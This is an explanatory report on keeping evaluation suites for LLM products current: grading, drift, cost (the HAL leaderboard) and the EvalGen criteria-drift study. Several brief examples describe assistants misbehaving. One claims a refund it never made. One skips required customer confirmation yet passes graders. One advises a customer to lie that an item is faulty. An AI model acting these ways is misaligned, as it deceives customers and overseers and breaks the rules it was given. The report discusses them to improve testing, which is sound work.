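# Keeping evaluation suites for LLM products current: cost, drift and failures nobody anticipated

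## What an evaluation suite is and how it goes out of date

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests for a product built on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text. A team runs the suite before it releases a change, much as programmers run tests on ordinary software. These tests are harder to write because the same input can produce a different output each time, and most requests have many acceptable answers. Somebody has to decide what counts as success and then build a way to check for it. Those decisions fit the product, its users and the team's expectations at the time, all of which later change.

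Commercial suites can be large and run often. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes one for an analytics agent. An agent is a model that works through several steps and calls software tools. Analysts inside the company wrote the suite's 519 questions, and an automated grader marks each answer pass or fail. The study used 574 runs from a 52-day period.

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that handles refunds, and its team keeps an evaluation suite of 300 tasks. All the figures in this example are invented.

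### One task in full

The shop rents its model from a provider. A harness is the software that turns the model into a product by giving it instructions, tools and memory. The instructions include a system prompt containing the refund policy, which the harness sends to the model with every conversation. The tools let the assistant look up orders and pay out money.

The suite tests the model and the harness together, and the harness can affect the results a good deal. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 through different commercial agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies. The model scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. The shop would therefore learn rather little about its own assistant from a published score for the model.

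In the vocabulary of Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, a task is one test with a defined input and a definition of success. A trial is one attempt at the task, and a grader is whatever scores the trial. One of the shop's 300 tasks might look like this:

| Part of the task | Content (assumed) |
| --- | --- |
| Input | The customer writes "sent the kettle back unopened, can i get my money". The order record shows a $40 card payment and a return 21 days after delivery. A second language model plays the customer and answers questions. |
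| Policy in the system prompt | Unopened goods that come back within 30 days earn a full refund to the original card. The assistant must state the amount and wait for the customer to agree before it pays. |
| Success rule | The database holds one new refund of $40 to that card and no other change. The assistant's messages give the amount and promise nothing beyond the policy. |
| Grader 1: code | Compares the database after the conversation with the expected state. |
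| Grader 2: LLM judge | Checks the messages against the policy and returns pass or fail on their content. |

A trial passes only if both graders pass it. The code grader checks the database because an assistant can say it made a refund when it didn't. The LLM judge, a language model given written criteria, grades what the assistant tells the customer about the $40, which can be worded in too many ways for code to grade well. The judge's verdicts can vary from run to run, so Anthropic recommends comparing them closely with human experts' grades. People can also grade trials directly, but this is slow.

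The customer's spelling errors are kept on purpose. The guide to vitals, a Tidyverse evaluation package for the R programming language, advises teams to use real support tickets as inputs and leave the errors in.

The kettle task resembles published ones, such as a task in the retail half of the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In that task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and asks how much money two choices would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the correct return and its messages contain 54.04 and 41.64.

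Because outputs vary, a team runs each task several times. If the kettle task passes in 8 of 10 trials (an assumed figure), the team can measure its reliability as the share of all possible groups of three trials in which all three passed. That is 56 of 120 groups, or 47%. Yao and colleagues call this measure pass^k, where k is the group size, and average it over tasks. In their 2024 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single trial, but its pass^8 score, for passing all eight of eight trials, was about 25%. For a refunds assistant, the second figure is closer to what customers experience, since each of them expects it to work.

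Anthropic's guide also separates capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite measures what the product can do. It starts with a low pass rate because the team fills it with tasks the assistant still gets wrong, such as splitting one refund between a card and a gift voucher. A regression suite measures whether the product still does what it used to do. Nearly all of its tasks should pass, and a fall in the score means something broke. In this example, 60 of the shop's tasks are capability tasks and 240 are regression tasks. Once the assistant passes a capability task reliably, the team moves it to the regression suite. If nearly every task passes and the team adds no harder ones, the suite is saturated and can no longer distinguish a better version from a worse one.

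All of this is offline evaluation, which shows how a version handles chosen situations before any customer uses it. An A/B test gives two versions to different groups of real customers and shows which one leads to better results. Production monitoring tracks errors and other measures across live conversations, showing how the product behaves at full scale. User feedback reveals problems the team had not thought of, but only from the few customers who complain. Transcript review, in which people read whole conversations, can reveal subtle faults that no automated check measures.

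Many teams have no suite. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, and 15 of them had no curated set of tasks and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the respondents who described their methods had people check outputs and 52% used LLM judges. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, so these figures are a rough indication of common practice.

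### What changes while the suite stands still

Suppose that the team finishes its 300 tasks in January and leaves them alone. By December five things may have moved.

The most visible change is to the product's features and policies. In March the shop cuts the return window from 30 days to 14. The kettle came back after 21 days, so the right answer is now a refusal. But the task still fails an assistant that refuses and passes one that follows the old rule. If the shop also starts to offer exchanges, no existing task covers them.

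Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026), in *Context2Agent Bench*, built this kind of change into a benchmark for support agents, with policies that shift over six stages. After each shift, they solved the old tickets again under the revised rules. They then sorted the tickets into three groups, which were old tickets whose rules had changed, old tickets whose rules had not, and new tickets for new rules. A product team could do the same after every policy change to learn which old answers to correct and which tasks still work as regression tests. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, work with a live food-delivery service whose procedures, tools and prompts all change. They generate a new test from the latest procedures, then freeze it while they compare versions. Scores on the old and new tests are not directly comparable, so the team also has to run the current product on the new test.

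Customers and their requests change too. In December many of the people who write to the shop have received a gift and have no order number, while every task from January begins with an order. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measured such changes in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, using English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024. Its main measure, MAUVE, falls towards 0 as two sets of text grow less alike. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different regions. WildChat came from a general chat service, and a shop's traffic may well change less, but the regional figure suggests that if the shop opens in a second country, its old tasks may not represent the new customers' requests well.

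The underlying model may change even if the team wants to keep it, because providers retire models on their own schedules. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and OpenAI at least six months for generally available ones. Kim collected 5,139 code changes in which developers appeared to be moving away from retired models, and 4.5% of the accompanying messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Developers may run tests without mentioning them, so the share of changes tested this way is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher to be reassuring.

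A new model also brings new weaknesses. Teams often, and sensibly, write tasks from past failures, but the suite then reflects the old model's weaknesses. Say the shop's old model tended to promise payment dates, and 40 tasks (assumed) check for that. The new model never promises dates but occasionally pays the same refund twice, which those 40 tasks would not detect. The total score can also rise while the model gets worse on some existing tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 public test items 50 times each on successive OpenAI models, changing only the model name. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three of their benchmarks, but between 5.0% and 8.3% of the items on each benchmark got reliably worse, meaning the pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

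The shop's LLM judge is also a rented model, and an update may make it more lenient about vague promises, which would raise the assistant's score even if its replies stayed the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score identical research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it useless for ranking them, although its scores still separated good code reviews from bad ones. It seems hard to predict how an update will change verdicts on refund conversations.

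Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes that the team set aside some items with fixed human grades and have the current judge score them again at regular intervals. A change in the product cannot affect those items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, this method caught an unannounced switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a problem this method can miss, in which the judge stays the same but agrees less with people because the cases have changed. For example, a judge that graded card refunds well may grade store credit badly, and a fixed set of old card refunds would not reveal this.

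Last, the team's standards change, partly because people revise their idea of a good answer as they read and grade more of them (researchers call this criteria drift). In January the shop's team passes any reply that gives the right amount. By summer, after several hundred conversations, the same people want to fail replies that put three paragraphs of apology before the amount, but the written criteria are still the ones from January.

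A team would notice the shorter return window more easily than the gift recipients, who have no effect on the score. The shorter window makes a correct assistant fail the kettle task, and somebody will look into a failing test.

### Three reasons a suite misses a failure

Some gaps in an evaluation suite come from drift, and others were there from the start. When a failure reaches customers after a clean test run, it helps to ask what the team had in place for that failure category (a named kind of failure, such as "invents a refund policy").

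Sometimes a test exists but is too weak or wrong. The policy in the kettle task tells the assistant to wait for the customer's agreement before it pays. If it pays at once, the database still ends in the expected state and the messages are still accurate, so both graders pass the trial. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their benchmark, where an agent can break the policy by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation and still get full marks. After March the kettle task is also wrong, because it rewards the old return window.

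The remedy is to repair the task or its graders, and both can be checked systematically for faults. Devanathan and colleagues altered each expected result in turn and confirmed that their grader rejected every altered version. They also wrote many tickets in pairs, with the same opening message but different correct outcomes, so that an agent that guesses a default answer fails at least one of each pair. Altering expected results tests only the existing checks, so it would not have revealed that the kettle task has no check for the customer's agreement.

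An untested category, by contrast, is a kind of failure that somebody had named but no test measured. Perhaps an engineer at the shop wrote in a planning document that a customer might open two conversations and collect the same refund in both. Every task starts with a single fresh conversation, and nobody got round to building a task with two. The team already knew enough to write the task, or to hold the release until somebody had tried the case by hand.

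An unanticipated category of failure is one that nobody had named before it occurred. For example, a shop's assistant might suggest that a customer who has missed the return deadline describe the item as faulty in order to qualify. If no one at the shop had thought of this, the suite would have no task for it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) assigns known failures to offline evaluation, before release, and new ones to online evaluation, meaning monitoring and A/B tests. But online evaluation can miss new failures too. The paper also suggests running the suite's checks on live conversations, where a check for invented policies would still pass the advice to lie. Complaints and transcript review are less restricted, because a customer or someone reading the transcripts can object to something no one had defined as a failure.

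The line between the last two categories depends on how broadly people name failures. "Gives bad advice" would cover the suggestion to lie, but with labels that broad, almost any failure looks anticipated afterwards. A stricter and more useful question is whether anyone had described the failure, before it occurred, closely enough for a colleague to write a task from the description. Answering that takes dated records of what the team had discussed, which outsiders seldom see.

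## What a suite costs: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and product teams

The refunds shop pays a provider for the models it uses in every test run. It also pays staff to write the tasks, check the graders, read transcripts and correct outdated answers, such as the one in the kettle task after March. Model bills are fairly easy to study because researchers who run large public benchmarks publish theirs. The evidence on staff time is weaker and comes mostly from interviews, surveys and companies' own accounts.

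### The bill for running the tests

A team can estimate its running cost with one multiplication:

running cost = changes tested × tasks × trials per task × (cost of one trial + cost of grading it)

A change here means any new version the team wants to test, whether it alters the prompt, a tool or the model. In *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications* (2024), Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, imagines a team that tries 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 examples each. Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. At $10 per million input tokens and 1,000 tokens per example, each example costs one cent, so the day costs 20 × 1,000 × $0.01 = $200. This assumes one trial per example and leaves out the cost of the model's output and the grading. Ng adds that on many of his projects, development costs were fairly negligible until evaluations began.

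The kettle task costs more than a cent because it is a conversation, and at each step the harness resends the system prompt and everything that has happened so far. Suppose the assistant needs ten model calls, the system prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 200 tokens to the conversation. The ten calls then use 29,000 input tokens, which cost about $0.15 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Suppose also that the assistant's output and the model that plays the customer bring the trial to $0.20, and the LLM judge adds $0.05. The code grader costs almost nothing.

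If the shop tests 20 changes a month, its bill depends heavily on how much of the suite it runs each time:

| Plan (all figures assumed) | Trials a month | Cost a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 300 tasks, three trials each, on every change | 18,000 | $4,500 |
| The 60 capability tasks on every change and the 240 regression tasks on four release candidates, three trials each | 6,480 | $1,620 |
| All 300 tasks, eight trials each, on every change | 48,000 | $12,000 |

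The second plan costs almost two thirds less than the first, but a regression may go unnoticed for several changes, and the team then has to work out which of them caused it. Twenty changes a month is a modest pace. The analytics suite that She and Lin studied ran 574 times in 52 days, or about 11 times a day. At that rate, the first plan would cost about $2,500 a day.

Grading can cost more than the trial. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, gives the example of PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. One attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model fees with OpenAI's o1. Grading it costs $66 with a small model as judge, but would cost about $830 with o1. A team that tests a cheap assistant with an expensive judge could also spend more on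 grading than on the trials.

Running a suite also takes time, which limits how many ideas a team can try in a day, whatever its budget. Ng estimates that 1,000 examples can take tens of minutes or even hours.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent

The best public records of what agent evaluations cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine existing benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They paired each model with one or two harnesses per benchmark. Their software recorded every model call and added up the charges. It also ran the tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

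The project ran 21,730 trials for about $40,000, or $1.84 per trial. The logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 115,000 per trial, which is over a hundred times the length of Ng's example. One pass cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark, a set of data-analysis tasks, and $452 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected those evaluations to cost about $20,000.

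The HAL benchmark most like the refunds suite is TAU-bench Airline, the airline half of τ-bench. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) calculated a median cost of $0.44 per task from HAL's records, with a range from $0.01 to $3.61. To run its 300 tasks three times each, the shop would pay $396 at the median cost, $9 at the lowest and about $3,250 at the highest. HAL used prices from September 2025, and model prices change quickly, so a team should replace these figures with its own after a small trial run.

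The HAL team spent about $1,000 on customer-service tests with an agent from the benchmark's official code. The results were worthless because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test itself. An automated search of the transcripts caught the problem, which the scores alone would not have revealed. A product team should probably budget for repeating some runs because of problems like this.

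A bigger weakness is that most of HAL's results come from only one trial per task. Kapoor and colleagues say that cost limited them to this, leaving most evaluations without statistical validation. Hugging Face estimates that running every combination of model and benchmark eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to roughly $320,000. The estimate multiplies the cost of a single run by eight, and nobody has spent that money. Hugging Face also reports that HAL has paused evaluations of new models to concentrate on reliability.

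Paying more did not reliably produce better results either. Online Mind2Web gives agents 300 tasks on live websites, such as setting the filters in an online shop. Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness completed 40% of them for $1,577. GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness completed 42% for $171. With 300 tasks and one trial each, a two-point gap could easily be chance, so the two seem to have done about equally well, although the first cost about nine times as much.

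That pair differs in both model and harness, but HAL also ran each model in the other harness:

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% for $246 | 40% for $1,577 |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning effort) | 42% for $171 | 32% for $736 |

For both models, Browser-Use cost at least four times as much. It may have helped Claude slightly, but GPT-5 did clearly worse with it. Higher reasoning effort, which adds cost by making a model generate more text before it answers, left accuracy unchanged or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. A wasteful harness raises the cost of every test and every real conversation, so it makes sense for the refunds team to record the cost of each trial next to its score.

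### Why agent suites are hard to shrink

The obvious way to save money is to run fewer tasks. Researchers have made large cuts to static question sets, in which a model gives one answer to each question. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing needed for HELM, a broad set of language-model tests from Stanford University, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A small sample can stand in for the full set because many of its thousands of questions separate the models in much the same way.

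Agent suites have fewer tasks to cut. Many start with only dozens or hundreds, each task takes a series of model calls, and the outcome varies from one trial to the next. Results also depend on the harness, so a small set of tasks that ranks agents well in one harness must also rank them well in harnesses nobody has tried yet.

Ndzomga tested a simple filter on agent benchmarks. It keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. The reasoning comes from exam statistics. If a fraction p of agents passes a task, the information it gives about differences in their ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This value is 0.25 when half of the agents pass, about 0.05 when 95% do, and zero when all or none do, so tasks that every agent passes or fails can't help rank them.

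The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, making a suite about 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller, which Hugging Face rounds to between 2 and 3.5 times. When Ndzomga tested agents in a harness that hadn't been used to choose the tasks, the best selection method for each benchmark still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less accurate. The filter also needs results from five to fifteen agents on the full test, and it failed on one benchmark where only four of the 65 tasks fell in the middle range.

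This suits a public leaderboard better than a product team. A leaderboard compares agents that may differ greatly, while the shop usually compares this week's assistant with last week's. The pairs that a reduced suite puts in the wrong order are probably the close ones, which are the ones the shop cares about. More seriously, the filter removes tasks that nearly every version passes, and the shop's 240 regression tasks are all like this. They contribute almost nothing to a ranking, but the team keeps them because one may suddenly start to fail.

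*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) tests how well scores can be estimated from a fifth of the tasks. It uses published outcomes from ten agent benchmarks to compare 14 methods of choosing tasks, none of which needs earlier results. The most accurate method overall groups tasks by features such as topic and length, then takes one from each group in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, it cut the cost from $225 to $47, and its estimate was 0.8 percentage points off the full score.

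That example is one of the better ones. The same method's median error was 1.8 points across all agents on that benchmark and 13 points on TAU-bench Airline, where a fifth of the suite is only ten tasks. Another method came within 4 points on the airline tasks, but a team would not know beforehand which method suits its own suite. Choosing tasks at random did fairly well on most benchmarks. Ndzomga's filter did worse than random choice on most of them, as one would expect from a method designed to preserve rankings. So a fivefold cut may be reasonable for a large suite if a rough score is enough, but it is a poor way to look for small regressions, which already need many trials to detect.

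A team that mainly wants to find failures should choose harder tasks. Asgari and colleagues had a language model guess how hard each task was and started with those it rated hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, agents failed 53% of the tasks chosen this way, compared with 27% of tasks chosen at random. The score on these harder tasks is a poor measure of overall performance, but engineers get more failures to study for the same money.

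### The time people spend

Pan and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on product teams. Their study, which ran from April to November 2025, combined 20 interviews of 30 to 90 minutes with a public survey of 47 questions. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and they analysed the 86 that described agents already in use. They write in their summary that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", which is more than the survey can support. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose several. About 23 of them said that people checked outputs, which does not show that people did most of the checking. With so few answers, chance alone could move the figure by about 15 points either way.

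The interviewed teams in regulated fields had no public data to use and spent months collecting and labelling their own. One team's customers each used different tools and needed their own local dialogue, so a single suite could not cover them all. Of the five teams that had a suite, one wrote it from scratch with answers from experts, and the other four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. LLM judges reduced the human work, but every interviewed team that used one also kept human reviewers. Some sent the reviewers the cases the judge was unsure about, plus a random sample of the rest. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, so practice elsewhere may differ.

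A second study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), looked at what teams do with their results. It draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, in organisations from tiny startups to very large companies. One researcher held all the interviews, each 45 to 60 minutes long, between February and May 2025, and two researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes. Twelve participants began with informal "vibe checks", trying the product and judging it by feel, and 15 worked with domain experts. Thirteen used some form of automated test, though only three actively used LLM judges.

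The main finding, which gives the paper its title, is that 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning results into improvements. One participant's team measured whether the product's answers rested on the customer's documents. When the participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends". Another participant described a low score that could have come from any of six interacting parts, so the team had to build a separate set of tests to find the cause. A team in this position pays for both sets of tests and may still change nothing.

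The kettle task is less prone to this problem because its graders check specific things. If the refund goes to the wrong card, the engineer knows where to start looking. She would learn far less from an average helpfulness score of 4.6 out of 10. The team also benefits from deciding before a test what it will do if the test fails.

The study is limited to what 19 people said about their own work, and van der Maden and colleagues found them through professional networks, social media and conferences. The number of participants who raised a theme doesn't show how common it is in the industry. Use of LLM judges may well have grown since early 2025. Neither this study nor the one by Pan and colleagues measured the hours or money that teams spend on evaluation.

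Hamel Husain, a consultant, writes in *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (2025), on his website hamel.dev, that his projects spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis (reading outputs to find out what goes wrong) and evaluation. He says that most of the effort goes into this reading and less into building automated checks. A team without a suite would still have to do much of the reading, so the figure greatly overstates the time a suite alone takes. He gives no breakdown by project. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he teaches a course on it with the researcher Shreya Shankar, described in Bakshi's *Takeaways from Lesson 1 of the AI Evals Course* (2025).

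Husain's advice on which checks to build is more useful than the percentage. If a line or two of code can catch an error, the check is probably worth having. An LLM judge takes much longer to build because someone has to compare its verdicts with people's and adjust it, so he would build one only for failures that justify the effort.

To compare the two costs, suppose the shop's staff cost $100 an hour and each of the 300 tasks takes an hour to write and check. Building the suite then costs $30,000. If one person spends a day a week on upkeep, that adds $41,600 a year. The cheaper testing plan in the table costs $19,440 a year, less than half the cost of upkeep, while the plan that runs every task on every change costs $54,000, more than upkeep. An hour per task may be too low, judging by the labour that went into auditing the tasks of some public benchmarks.

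### Who looks after the suite

Anthropic tried several arrangements for its own suites. In the one that worked best, dedicated evaluation teams own the core infrastructure, while product teams and domain experts write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. The guide recommends that product teams treat this work as routine, like maintaining ordinary software tests.

The split makes sense for the shop too. The manager who cuts the return window to 14 days knows the kettle answer has to change, but may not know how to edit the test database. The engineer who can edit it may not hear about the new policy for weeks, so somebody needs to be clearly responsible for telling them.

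The guide also describes two outside companies. Descript makes a video-editing agent. Its staff first graded outputs by hand and later moved to LLM judges. The product team writes the judges' criteria, and people periodically check the verdicts against their own. Descript regularly runs one suite for quality and another for regressions. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started building evaluations later, when it already had many users. Its AI team took three months to build a system that runs the agent and checks its code automatically. The system also has other agents try out the apps in a browser and uses LLM judges to assess things like whether the agent followed instructions. The guide does not give the number of people involved or the hours they spent on upkeep, so the cost cannot be calculated from the three months.

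A first suite can be much smaller than Bolt's. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to a product tend to have large effects that a small suite can detect. Ng, in his letter in *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5, MCP Gains Momentum*, a 2025 issue of the newsletter The Batch, suggests starting with about five examples. He thinks many teams put off automated tests because they imagine a huge investment at the start. In one of his examples, which involves a refund, the team could begin by testing only whether the agent makes the correct refund request, and leave its message to the customer for later. For the kettle task, that would mean building the code grader first and adding the LLM judge when there is time.

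Language models can take over some of the work. Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to write tasks with Claude Code, its coding agent. A post on hamel.dev describes a less successful trial, in which Claude rushed to build evaluators and ask for approval without helping the people involved understand their data. One evaluator, for a system that transfers phone calls, checked four different failures at once. This is a single trial, and newer models may do better. Still, if Husain is right that most of the time goes into understanding failures, a tool that only writes the checks faster will save less time than it seems to.

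### Whether the expense pays

The strongest commercial argument for a suite is that it lets a team adopt new models faster. Anthropic's guide claims that when a better model comes out, teams without evaluations face weeks of testing, while teams with them can adjust their prompts and upgrade in days. The guide offers no data for this, and Anthropic sells models, so it benefits when customers switch quickly to its new ones.

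Anthropic's *Evals for Taste* (2026), the summary of a conference talk by Jiri De Jonghe, gives the claim some support. It describes a suite for an agent that makes presentation slides, which De Jonghe's team built from real users' projects. For each change of model, the suite measures quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. That time covers only the tests, and the team still has to read the results, adjust the prompts and decide. De Jonghe also co-wrote the guide, so the talk is not independent confirmation.

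Pan and colleagues found good evidence that changing models is hard. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because their agents' prompts and tests were tailored to the old model's behavior, and upgrading would have broken the agents. This evidence supports the need for testing, but it doesn't show how much time a suite saves. Teams can't always avoid switching, because providers retire old models.

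A suite can also give a quick answer that is wrong, and a team could reject a better model because of it. According to Anthropic's guide, Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo had to build a new set of tests to see the improvement.

Whether the suite pays for itself at the shop depends on how many model changes the shop makes and how much time the suite saves on each. With the cheaper testing plan, the suite costs about $61,000 a year after the initial $30,000. If it saves two engineers three weeks each per model change, worth $24,000 at the assumed hourly rate, three changes a year would cover the annual cost. If it saves them only one week each, the shop would need eight. These figures leave out the value of catching failures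 before customers see them, which could easily exceed the savings in engineers' time but is much harder to estimate.

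## Whether success criteria can be written in advance: the EvalGen study

The estimate of an hour per task assumes that someone at the shop can define a good answer before writing the check for it. That is easy for the kettle's $40 and harder for the message that goes with it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool, EvalGen, to help people turn criteria into graders. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they watched nine practitioners try to write down what they wanted from a model's outputs. At least five revised their criteria as they read the outputs, and these revisions turned out to be the main obstacle to building graders.

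### How EvalGen chooses graders

An LLM judge has the same weaknesses as the model it grades, so someone has to check the judge. EvalGen is meant to make that checking quicker. It is an extension to ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts.

The user starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 suggests pass/fail criteria from the prompt in plain language, such as a limit on length. The user can edit or delete these, add others, and choose whether code or an LLM judge should check each one. GPT-4 then writes several candidate graders for every criterion. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the grader that agrees best with those marks. To save time, the user gives each output one overall mark, and EvalGen assumes a good output passes every criterion.

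Agreement combines two figures. Coverage, c, is the share of bad outputs that the grader fails. The false failure rate, f, is the share of good outputs that it also fails. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of c and 1 − f:

alignment = 2c(1 − f) / (c + 1 − f)

A grader that fails everything has perfect coverage, but it scores zero because it also fails every good output.

The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that writes criteria and graders without asking anyone which criteria matter. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products, and two of the researchers marked 49 as bad. EvalGen's four graders together caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set also wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones, so a team using either would spend a lot of time on false alarms. In a second test, on information extracted from 84 conversations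 between doctors and patients, each system caught only a third of the bad outputs. The researchers picked EvalGen's criteria themselves and presumably knew the outputs well by then, so a newcomer might do worse.

### Nine people and a hundred tweets

The nine participants were recruited through a Twitter post, and all had built systems on language models. They included engineers, startup executives and consultants. Each had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of graders while thinking aloud. The researchers supplied the task because the participants' own data might be confidential. For each of 100 tweets, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities and describe each one in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants could change the prompt, and three did.

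Six of the nine people began by asking for suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion and then asked, and two graded some outputs first. Eight found that the suggestions reflected what they wanted, but many became less sure once they were grading.

Five participants saw kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of and wanted to add criteria to cover them. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

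Shankar and colleagues call both kinds of change criteria drift. They describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. Starting with grading didn't solve this, because participants still refined their criteria later, and some went back to change earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. EvalGen would then favour graders that applied a standard this person didn't hold.

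Participants interpreted even the rule about hashtags differently. One thought that #Nike in a tweet should produce no entry for Nike at all. Another wanted the entry, but without the symbol. Both got the same code grader, which looked for the # character and matched only the second person's grades. More grading wouldn't have helped the first person, because every candidate grader was based on the second person's reading of the rule. The shop could have this problem with "state the amount" if one reviewer accepts "a full refund" and another insists on "$40".

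At the end, participants rated how well the graders agreed with their own grades. Ratings ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. The researchers attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to settle criteria completely before people judge outputs. Nine people spending under an hour on a task that wasn't theirs is limited evidence for such a strong claim. The shop's manager has a written policy and knows what customers complain about, so the shop's criteria would probably start out firmer. The participants' criteria might also have settled with more time. The researchers doubt this, because participants were reacting to the model's outputs, and new outputs would keep prompting new changes. They point out that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they see more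 students' work. The parallel makes the finding more believable, but the sessions were too short to show whether criteria eventually settle, and the researchers didn't follow any product into use.

### Why a new model can reopen old criteria

If people form their criteria partly in response to outputs, the criteria depend partly on the model that produced those outputs. Shankar and colleagues therefore argue that any change to the prompt or the model can cause criteria drift again.

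Suppose replies from the shop's old model always included the time a refund takes to arrive, five working days. Nobody wrote a criterion for this because nobody ever saw a reply without it. The new model's replies include only the refund amount. They pass every existing grader, but the people who wrote the criteria would call them incomplete if they read them.

So a team that changes its model should read a batch of new outputs before it trusts a score based on the old criteria. It doesn't have to revisit every criterion. The kettle refund is $40 however the new model words its reply, so the code grader that checks the database can stay as it is.

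### Learning from outputs or fitting criteria to them

A less flattering explanation for criteria drift is that people adjust their standards to whatever outputs they happen to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility after a study of five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models. Each person and model wrote criteria for three scenarios, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease, after reading only the prompt. They then read three outputs and revised their criteria or added new ones.

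People wrote about as many criteria in the second stage as in the first, but on different subjects. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had seen some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2. Criteria requiring that the model ask the person follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 in the first stage to 0.6 in the second.

Dietitians wrote some of the later criteria to correct the outputs. One ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended them. They copied other criteria from the outputs. After reading an answer that opened by calling a product a poor choice, one dietitian wrote that answers should give this verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues compare these copied criteria to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model learns the quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. They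 ask how much apparent criteria drift is really this kind of copying.

The two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule in the EvalGen sessions may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that kept breaking it. The later study can't separate these explanations either, because everyone saw the same three outputs for each scenario. A better test would show two groups different outputs. Criteria that reflect real needs should turn up in both groups, while criteria fitted to the outputs should differ between them. The shop can do a rough version of this by asking a colleague who has read a different batch whether they want the same change.

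Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any output, then review outputs if the budget allows. This at least leaves a record of what the experts wanted before the model could influence them. But the researchers have not tried the procedure on a real product or tested which set of criteria produces more reliable scores.

People's grades can also vary when the criteria and the output stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system, which made a new selection for the second round. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same in both rounds, though participants didn't know it would return.

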